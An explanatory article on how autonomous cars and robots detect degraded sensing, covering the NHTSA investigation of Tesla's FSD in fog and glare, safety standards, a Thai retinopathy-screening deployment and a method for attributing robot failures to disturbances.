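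If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, responding makes sense when the response does less than 9% as much harm as it would prevent in a real fault. Half a second of test movements easily meets this condition, but cancelling the trip may not. A detector can therefore have several thresholds, with a brief check at the lowest and a full stop at the highest. Alerting a driver is a special case, because a driver who has had ten false alarms may ignore the eleventh.

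### Stopping, slowing down or handing over

A correct alarm doesn't help if it comes too late. If the detector takes 1 second and the driver takes another 2 seconds to look up and brake, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry covers 90 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 30²/(2·7) ≈ 64 metres, for a total of 154 metres. At 20 metres per second, the total is 89 metres, so in fog with 100 metres of visibility, only the slower car can stop in time.

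Slowing down is often the best first response to a suspected fault. It requires little information about the surroundings, does little harm if the alarm was false, and gives both the detector and the driver more time.

Stopping is safest for many robot arms, but a walking robot falls over if its motors switch off, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. The fallback must also work without the failed part. A car whose cameras have failed can brake, but it can't find a gap and pull onto the hard shoulder.

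Handing over control works only if the person is paying attention and can perceive more than the machine. A driver can shade her eyes from the sun, but may see no further than a camera in thick fog. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers lane-keeping systems that drive without constant supervision, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in ten seconds, and the system needs a working sensor to keep driving safely over that distance.

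Sometimes the machine or an operator can remove the cause of a likely failure. Sobolewski and colleagues ran a real Franka arm with a monitor that estimated the risk of failure at every step. The estimate rose to nearly 1 when the room went almost dark. It fell after they restored the light, and the robot finished its task.

### The Tesla investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating failures of degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it at all times.

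NHTSA's investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency broadly described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

By the time it closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. It gives this history:

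- In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.
- On 28 June 2024, Tesla began work on an improved version. It had reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to the agency the day before.
- Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and estimated that the improved version, had it been installed, may have affected three of them.

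By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected some of the crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference to the other six. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

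On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It criticised both Tesla's original detector and the updated version. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents, and did not yet know which cars had the update.

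The nine crashes are good evidence that the detector can fail in common conditions, but they don't show how often it does. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and a collection of crashes leaves out every occasion on which the detector worked. The summaries also don't compare FSD with people driving through the same fog.

NHTSA's next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks for much of the missing evidence. Its 24 requests include the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how long after that the alert and the handover occur. It asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether these caused more missed cases. In 2024 Tesla changed the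 colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers.

One of NHTSA's requests in its FSD crash probe concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. However, its contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence for that claim.

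Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and the false alarms. Neither Tesla's answers nor a recall over this defect appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

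Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Teslarati. He says Tesla turned off its radars to increase safety. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information.

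Some fusion networks do worse with one corrupted sensor than with the sound sensor alone, and a car that brakes for every false radar echo is dangerous. But when the errors of both sensors are known, the car can resolve conflicting readings by weighting each one by its accuracy. Disagreement can also reveal a fault that neither sensor could reveal alone. A car with only cameras cannot make this comparison with another kind of sensor when glare or fog affects all its forward views.

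As proof, Musk said that Waymo's robotaxis, which use lidar and radar, can't drive on highways. Futurism points out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Musk also conceded to Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek replies that such radars are now common.

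Cost is another argument. In April 2025 Musk estimated that a Tesla costs about a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). A cheaper system can reach more drivers, which would save more lives if it were safer than a human, but the lower cost doesn't help a particular car in fog.

Tesla said on the same call that it had a fix for glare called direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company claimed that this method eliminates the degradation glare causes. If the method uses the camera's raw light measurements, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover detail from pixels that the sun has completely saturated, or show a car hidden behind dust. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

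### Blinded cameras, broken cameras and safety standards

A camera blinded by the sun still passes every electrical test and correctly records a white scene. The glare may end at the next bend, so the car can slow down until it does. If the camera is broken, the car shouldn't start another trip until the camera is repaired.

In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can overcome darkness, and exposure settings can handle some bright light. The detector therefore has to determine whether visibility is still reduced after the car has tried these remedies.

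Missing images are easier to detect than glare or fog. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* describes a separate recall for a software fault that could leave the rear-view image blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse. A simple program can check whether a picture has arrived, but detecting glare or fog requires assessing whether the picture shows enough of the road.

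ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, covers faults in electronic hardware and software. The manufacturer has to show that the car detects a dangerous fault and reaches a safe state before the fault can cause harm. For the most critical functions, the standard sets a target that at most 1% of the hardware's total failure rate should come from single faults that lead directly to danger and have no safety mechanism to catch them.

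A blinded camera falls under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Engineers must identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, reduce the risk, and look for conditions they have not thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to learned components and adds guidance on training data and on monitoring during use. Under these documents, manufacturers largely choose the detector and its thresholds themselves, but must justify their choices.

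ISO 13849 describes several designs for safety functions in industrial machinery. In one common design, category 3, no single fault may disable the function. This is hard to prove for a large neural network, so engineers usually put the emergency stop and the limits on speed and force in separate, simpler circuits that work whatever the policy commands.

### A system that refused too often

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, had the opposite problem to Tesla's detector. It rejects poor-quality photographs instead of assessing them. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

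In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. The cameras worked, but most clinics had no room staff could darken, and pupils shrink in bright light. The software could reject an image with slight blur or one dark area even when it could have made a strong prediction from the rest.

Under the original rules, a patient whose image the software rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some were frustrated when the software rejected images they thought were good enough. If patients had both eyes photographed and rejections were independent, about 38% of them would have at least one image rejected. The true share was probably lower, because a small pupil or a bright room tends to spoil both pictures.

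A lower quality threshold would have reduced the number of rejected images but might have led to missed disease. Instead, the team had specialists first review each rejected image alongside the patient's records, so that only patients who needed an appointment had to travel. A curtain or a dark room would have addressed the cause, which was bright light in the clinic. An engineer who tests a detector only on good laboratory images cannot foresee how often it will reject images taken in a bright clinic.

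### Finding out which disturbance matters

When several things are wrong at once, a technician needs to know which one to fix. Detecting a disturbance doesn't answer this, because a visible change may do no harm. Sobolewski and colleagues define the contribution of disturbance k as the reduction in failure risk from removing it alone:

Δₖ = risk with all present disturbances − risk with all of them except k.

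Directly measuring how a disturbance affects the risk of failure requires repeating the same task with and without it. The software instead estimates the effect from one image and the written instruction. One network splits the image's features into a description of the scene and a separate block of numbers for each known disturbance, such as fog. Training pushes a block towards zero when its disturbance is absent. A second network predicts the risk of failure from all these numbers. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the software sets the fog block to zero and recalculates the risk.

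The dataset contained 2,500 simulated episodes for each of two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, with changes to lighting, table, camera view, blur, fog and extra objects. The software was trained on 60% of the episodes and recognised whether each disturbance was present with over 99% accuracy. Its estimates of Δₖ had an average error of about 0.10 for OpenVLA and 0.02 to 0.06 for π0.5. The best of three general vision-language models had errors of 0.21 to 0.33, although the stronger of those models also recognised the disturbances more than 90% of the time.

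Combined disturbances can mislead a technician who fixes one at a time. Altering either the lighting or the camera view was enough to make OpenVLA fail. With both altered, the software estimated that correcting only the lighting would lower the failure risk by 0.04, and correcting only the view would lower it by 0.19. It estimated that correcting both would lower the risk by 0.86, close to the measured 0.85.

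In the real-robot test, π0.5 controlled a Franka arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, with 25 episodes per condition. The table compares the measured reduction in failure risk with the software's estimate and with the score from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the general models.

| Disturbance | Measured | Estimated | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog (added by software) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
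| Blur (added by software) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The close match is less impressive than it looks because most of the episodes used to calculate the measured values were also in the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol also had a harder task, since it was given only a few examples and rated each disturbance's responsibility from 0 to 10, which is not quite the quantity that was measured.

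The method works only for disturbances that someone has listed and labelled beforehand. It is also much better at judging disturbances than at predicting the policy's own mistakes. From the first image of a disturbed OpenVLA episode, it predicted failure with an AUC of 0.92. On undisturbed episodes, the AUC was 0.51, about chance, and rose only to 0.72 by the last image. Because the method uses single images, it can't attribute a failure to a weak motor or a rotated command frame. To identify those faults, the robot still has to compare its movements with its commands.
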